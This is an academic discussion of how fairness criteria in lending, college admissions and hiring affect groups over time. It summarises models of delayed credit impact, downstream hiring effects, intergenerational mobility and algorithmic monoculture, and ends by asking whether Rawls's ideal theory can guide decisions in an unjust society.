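Fair equality of opportunity (FEO) concerns people's prospects over a lifetime, but most of the criteria described so far judge one decision at a time. A loan changes the borrower's credit record, and a college place changes which jobs a student can get and perhaps what the student's children start with. Several researchers have built mathematical models of such sequences of decisions to find out whether fairness at one step leads to fairness at the next.

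### When a loan harms the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what happens to credit scores once borrowers have repaid or defaulted. Hardt was one of the authors. Each score x goes with a chance of repaying, ρ(x). Repaying raises a borrower's score by c₊ points and defaulting lowers it by c₋, so the expected change from a loan is

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) − c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

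In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan improves the expected score only if the chance of repaying is above two-thirds.

We can use these values to work out what happens to Group B in the earlier example with four risk levels. The last two rows use the version of each rule that makes the fewest mistakes.

| Policy | Group B applicants approved (of 100) | Change in Group B's average score |
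|---|---|---|
| Approve only those with a 90% chance of repaying | 6 | +3.15 |
| Approve those with a 60% or 90% chance | 22 | +0.75 |
| Equal opportunity criterion | 44 | −17.4 |
| Demographic parity | 48 | −20.7 |

Under the equal opportunity criterion, more of Group B's creditworthy applicants get loans, but the extra defaults outweigh their gains, so the next lender will see a group with worse credit than before.

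If a lender approves a group's applicants in order, starting with the safest, the group's average credit score rises at first and then falls, eventually below where it started. It peaks when the next borrower's score is expected to stay the same. Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. The effect of a fairness criterion on the group depends on how many applicants it leads the lender to approve.

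| Effect on the group's average score | Condition |
|---|---|
| Rises more than under profit-seeking | The approval rate is above the profit-seeking rate, but below the higher rate that produces the same gain |
| Rises less than under profit-seeking | The rate is below the profit-seeking rate, or above that higher rate but not yet harmful |
| Stays the same | Gains and losses cancel out |
| Falls | The rate is higher still |

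A lender that seeks only profit never lowers the average in this model, because Liu and colleagues assume that it requires a higher chance of repayment than its borrowers need. A default costs the lender the whole loan, while repayment earns it only the interest. If a default costs four times as much as a repaid loan earns, the lender needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even, compared with 67% for the borrower.

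Both demographic parity and the equal opportunity criterion can lead a lender to approve too many people in the protected group, especially when that group is small, because the lender then loses less by doing so than by refusing profitable customers in the large group. Neither rule is safer in general, but the equal opportunity criterion is safer if the groups' scores differ only in their average, the chance of repaying rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone above the disadvantaged group's average score would help that group.

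The equal opportunity criterion can also reduce lending to the group it is meant to protect. Suppose 30 of 100 disadvantaged applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 10% chance. In an equally large advantaged group, 50 have a 90% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. A lender that requires at least an 80% chance of repayment approves fewer disadvantaged applicants, but it approves 79% of those who would repay, compared with 64% in the advantaged group. The criterion requires these rates to be equal, and the cheapest way for the lender to equalise them is to turn away about six of the 30 safe disadvantaged applicants.

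The simulation used the TransUnion scores from Hardt, Price and Srebro's credit study, for black and white borrowers only. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered black borrowers' average score. Equal opportunity and seeking profit had about the same effect as each other, and neither lowered the average. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that no rule lowered the average.

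The simulation probably exaggerates the harm because Liu and colleagues, as the 2016 study did, counted defaults on any account, which are much more common than defaults on a particular new loan. They also modeled only one round of lending and assumed that being refused does not affect a person's score. If the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, it lends that group too little, so fairness criteria are more likely to help.

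Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender that can predict the effects of its loans should maximise the disadvantaged group's average score within a limit on lost profit, without comparing the groups. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that limits delayed harm directly. The user sets a limit on the probability that the method will return a model with unfair long-term effects. A rising score would not be enough for FEO, because Group B could gain a few points after every loan and still remain far behind Group A.

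### College admission followed by hiring

Later decision makers may also react to an earlier fairness rule. In *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action*, Kannan, Roth and Ziani (2018) model a college that admits students by exam and an employer that hires from its graduates. Students differ in how well prepared they are when they apply to college, and this preparation determines their value to employers. Exam scores and grades measure it with random error. Equal opportunity here means that equally prepared students have the same chance of being both admitted and hired, whatever their group.

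Using the same exam cut-off for everyone does not give equally prepared students the same chance of a job, because the employer also considers group averages. Suppose preparation averages 60 in one group and 50 in the other, with a standard deviation of 10 in both, and grades measure preparation with a random error that has the same standard deviation. For simplicity, suppose also that the college admits everyone. The employer's best estimate of a graduate's preparation is then halfway between the graduate's grade and the group's average. An employer that wants an estimate of at least 65 will require a grade of 70 from the first group and 80 from the second. A student whose preparation is 70 has a 50% chance of getting the required grade if they are in the first group, and a 16% chance if they are in the second.

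What the college can do about this depends on how much the employer learns from grades.

| Situation | Can the college secure equal chances for equal types? |
|---|---|
| The exam measures type perfectly | Yes, by admitting only students good enough for every employer |
| The exam is imperfect and the college reports no grades | Yes, with a high enough cut-off for everyone |
| The exam is imperfect, grades are informative, and there is one employer with a known standard | Probably not |
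| The same, but with several employers or an uncertain standard | Only by admitting nobody |

In the first two cases, college admission is such a strong signal that employers hire every graduate, so nobody has a reason to look at group membership. Some leading business schools do withhold grades. But the method works only for very selective colleges, and most well-prepared students might not get in.

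The last case is impossible for a fairly simple reason. A student's chance of a job is the chance of admission multiplied by the chance of a good enough grade. If an employer sets different grade bars for the two groups, unequal admission chances would have to offset the difference for students of every type. But if admission chances rise with exam scores, the best-prepared students in both groups are almost certain to be admitted, so their admission chances can't offset it. Every employer must therefore set the same bar for both groups, which would require the admitted students from each group to have the same distribution of types. Kannan and colleagues prove that no such admission rule can achieve this when the groups start out different.

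The result depends on employers that care only about productivity and are free to use group membership, which anti-discrimination law often forbids. The model also assumes that the college teaches students nothing and only sorts them by what they already know. Kannan and colleagues explicitly take unequal schooling before college as given, so their goal is more modest than FEO. Still, the model gives another reason to doubt RAWLSNET's assumption that employers would keep treating graduates the same way if admissions changed.

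### Places for children from poorer families

*Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (Heidari and Kleinberg, 2021) models a society in which education does change people's prospects. The society has a disadvantaged and an advantaged class. Ability, a, ranges from 0 to 1 and has the same distribution in both. If given a college place, a disadvantaged student succeeds with probability σa and an advantaged one with probability σa + τ, where τ is the benefit of a better start. Colleges have places for a share α of the population. Disadvantaged students who succeed join the advantaged class, and their children are born into it.

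This society wants as many successful students as possible over all generations, and counts each generation's successes γ times as much as those of the generation before, with γ below 1. It gives no weight to equality itself. If only the present generation counted, it would admit the students most likely to succeed. But success also gives a poorer student's children a better start, so the society should choose the poorer of two students with equal chances. It should also accept some poorer students whose chances are slightly lower than those of richer students it turns away.

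Heidari and Kleinberg prove that favouring poorer students is optimal whenever the disadvantaged share of the population is above

φ* = 1 − (ασ/2τ) × (1 + √(1 + 2τγ/(1 − γ))),

or above the nearer limit if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1 − α. A preference is therefore optimal more often when places are plentiful, the advantage of a better start is small, and society cares more about the future.

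When α = 0.2, σ = 0.6, τ = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, society should favour poorer students only while more than 65% of people are disadvantaged. Raising γ to 0.9 lowers this threshold to 42%. When γ is above about 0.975, the threshold is zero, so society should keep favouring poorer students until no one is disadvantaged.

Once society reaches the tipping point, it uses the same threshold for both classes, but that threshold is so high that no disadvantaged student can meet it. With γ at 0.9 and no other route between classes, 42% of the population would remain disadvantaged forever, and their children would never get a college place despite being as able as everyone else's. FEO rules this out. In the model, helping poorer students can be efficient, but it stops being efficient well before opportunities are equal.

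These results assume that society can observe ability perfectly, that the advantage of a better start never changes, and that parents do not react to the policy. They also assume that disadvantaged families are at least as likely to rise by other routes as advantaged families are to fall. If falling is more likely, the disadvantaged class grows unless society intervenes, and the best policy includes a permanent preference for disadvantaged people. The best size for this preference can change abruptly. When nearly everyone is disadvantaged, the early losses from a large preference are too great, so society settles for a small one. Once the advantaged class is big enough, a large preference becomes worthwhile.

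### Fair admissions and a permanent gap

Each of these models begins with some difference between the groups. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) begins with two identical groups and a college that satisfies equalised odds in every generation. People are either high or low types. The college fills all its places, takes high types first, and admits the same share of each type from both groups. Pokharel and colleagues prove that only one non-random rule meets all three conditions.

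In the basic version, people who attend college become high types with probability p, whatever their group. Those who do not attend have a much lower chance of being high types in the next generation. Chance sometimes puts one group ahead, but on average the gap closes. It closes more slowly when college is more effective, because the leading group's advantage is more secure. In small populations, the temporary gaps can be very large. With about 10 people in each group and college places for a tenth of the population, nearly all the high types came from one group at some point in a typical run of 100 generations.

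The second version gives the leading group a small benefit from its networks. Its members who miss out on college get an extra chance, ε, of being high types, for instance because successful people prefer to hire from their own group. Any positive ε produces a permanent gap. If college has places for 30% of the population, p is 90% and ε is 3%, solving Pokharel and colleagues' equations gives high-type shares of about 35% in the leading group and about 20% in the trailing group. The leading group also gets about 62% of the college places. If ε reaches 15%, the trailing group ends up with no high types and no college places.

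An auditor who checked error rates in any one generation would find nothing wrong with this college. FEO still fails, because two people who start with the same talent can expect different futures depending on their group. But the model makes a lead unusually easy to keep, because the leading group gets the whole benefit, and the benefit is the same size whether that group is ahead by one person or by half the population. In reality, a small lead would probably bring a smaller benefit. The gap also persisted in a simulation with a continuous range of abilities, although that simulation again gave the whole benefit to the leading group.

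### When every employer uses the same system

Fishkin's book *Bottlenecks* (2014) takes a different approach to opportunity over a life. It focuses on bottlenecks, which are things people need in order to reach many different goals, such as a degree, the ability to read, or money. Fishkin imagines a society in which one test at 16 decides who can enter every attractive career. Fairer access to tutoring would help, but families would still organise childhood around the test, and anyone who failed would have no other way into those careers. He would rather create other routes, so that less depends on any one test.

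An algorithm that many organisations share could become such a bottleneck. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman raised this concern in 2022, and it is the main one that Hedden and Raghavan criticise in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). A person rejected by one employer can normally hope that the next will judge differently, but if both use the same system, the second rejection may be automatic. Kyle Behm, for example, applied for job after job without success, then learned that the employers all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Creel and Hellman think such exclusion is a problem even when the people excluded do not share a race or sex. Creel later suggested that employers add some randomness to how they screen applications.

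Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm does not change the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, 10 will be left without one either way. Once the first employer hires its top choice, the runner-up becomes the top choice at the second, so one rejection does not lead to rejection everywhere. Separate algorithms can also keep excluding the same person. Suppose one employer ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. A and C get the two jobs. If both employers reverse their rankings the next year, B is still unemployed.

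This argument is strong for hiring but weaker for lending, because the number of loans is not fixed. In the original lending example, the lender approved 80% of Group A's repayers and 50% of Group B's. If three lenders use the same classifier, the repayers it refuses will not get a loan from any of them. If the three make independent mistakes at these rates, about 99% of Group A's repayers and 88% of Group B's will get at least one offer. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 12, although more defaulters also get loans.

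Real lenders' mistakes are partly correlated, and the correlation may differ between groups. Suppose each of the three lenders approves half of the repayers in both groups, which satisfies the equal opportunity criterion. Their mistakes are independent in Group A, but in Group B they all refuse the same people, because those people lack the same piece of credit history. After three applications, 88% of Group A's repayers have an offer, compared with 50% of Group B's, a difference that can't be detected from any single lender's error rates.

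Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared system may learn too little. If the first few people it considers from an unfamiliar background happen to do badly, it may stop choosing people like them and never discover its mistake. Several separate systems are less likely to all have the same bad luck. In simulations of repeated choices between two options, society identified the better one more often when more independent systems were choosing. A shared system could deliberately try candidates whose performance is hard to predict, and a study of one large company's hiring data found that an algorithm of this kind selected a more diverse group. But recruiters want the best candidate now and may be unwilling to experiment for the benefit of later employers.

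Separate systems also favour people who send more applications, since each one is another chance of a favourable mistake. Wealthier people can often afford to apply more widely, which gives a principle about class a reason to prefer a shared algorithm, provided that its single judgement does not itself depend on family background.

### Can an ideal principle guide decisions in an unjust society?

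Rawls presented FEO as part of ideal theory, which assumes that people comply with the principles of justice and that circumstances are reasonably favourable. Nonideal theory concerns how to respond to injustice, with the ideal as its guide. Many philosophers doubt that the ideal helps. Charles Mills argued that theories which begin with a just society leave out actual oppression and so misrepresent how injustice works. Amartya Sen argued that ranking imperfect societies does not require a description of perfect justice, and that such a description would not be enough to rank them, because they may fall short of it in different ways.

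Sahlgren's *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* discusses a similar criticism by Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton, who had argued that fair machine learning does ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers choose a measure that would be equal in a fair world, treat any gap as a departure from fairness, and adjust the model to close it. Lenders, for example, might well approve similar shares of each group if FEO held and talent were equally common in every group. But Liu and colleagues found that imposing this demographic parity on unequal groups could worsen the disadvantaged group's credit.

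Sahlgren describes six nonideal approaches. The examples in this table come from cases discussed earlier.

| Approach | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negativist | Reducing particular injustices without defining perfect fairness | Replacing cost as the label in the health algorithm |
| Comparativist | Choosing the fairest of the available options | Comparing Amsterdam's model with its caseworkers |
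| Transitional | Moving towards an ideal in steps and weighing the costs along the way | A temporary preference for poorer students |
| Attentive to causes | Finding out how past injustice shaped the data | Asking why fewer people in Group B would repay |
| Attentive to effects | Finding out what people do with the predictions | Allowing for employers' reactions to an admissions policy |
| Partial compliance | Expecting that others will not act fairly | Planning for employers that judge people by group averages |

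Sahlgren concludes that these approaches and the ideal one address different questions and can complement each other. This seems right, though it gives Rawls's principle a smaller role than he intended. We can see that the health algorithm's label was wrong without a theory of justice. But suppose one lending rule approves more creditworthy people in Group B and another leaves fewer of the group in default. Choosing between them requires some view about which opportunities matter most, and FEO provides one.

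Fair equality of opportunity is less helpful on timing. When the society in Heidari and Kleinberg's model reaches its tipping point, continuing to favour poorer students would mean fewer successes overall, as that society counts them. Rawls ranks fair opportunity above income, so the principle gives the society a reason to continue until class no longer affects anyone's prospects. But it does not settle how many generations that should take, or which of today's applicants should give up their places.
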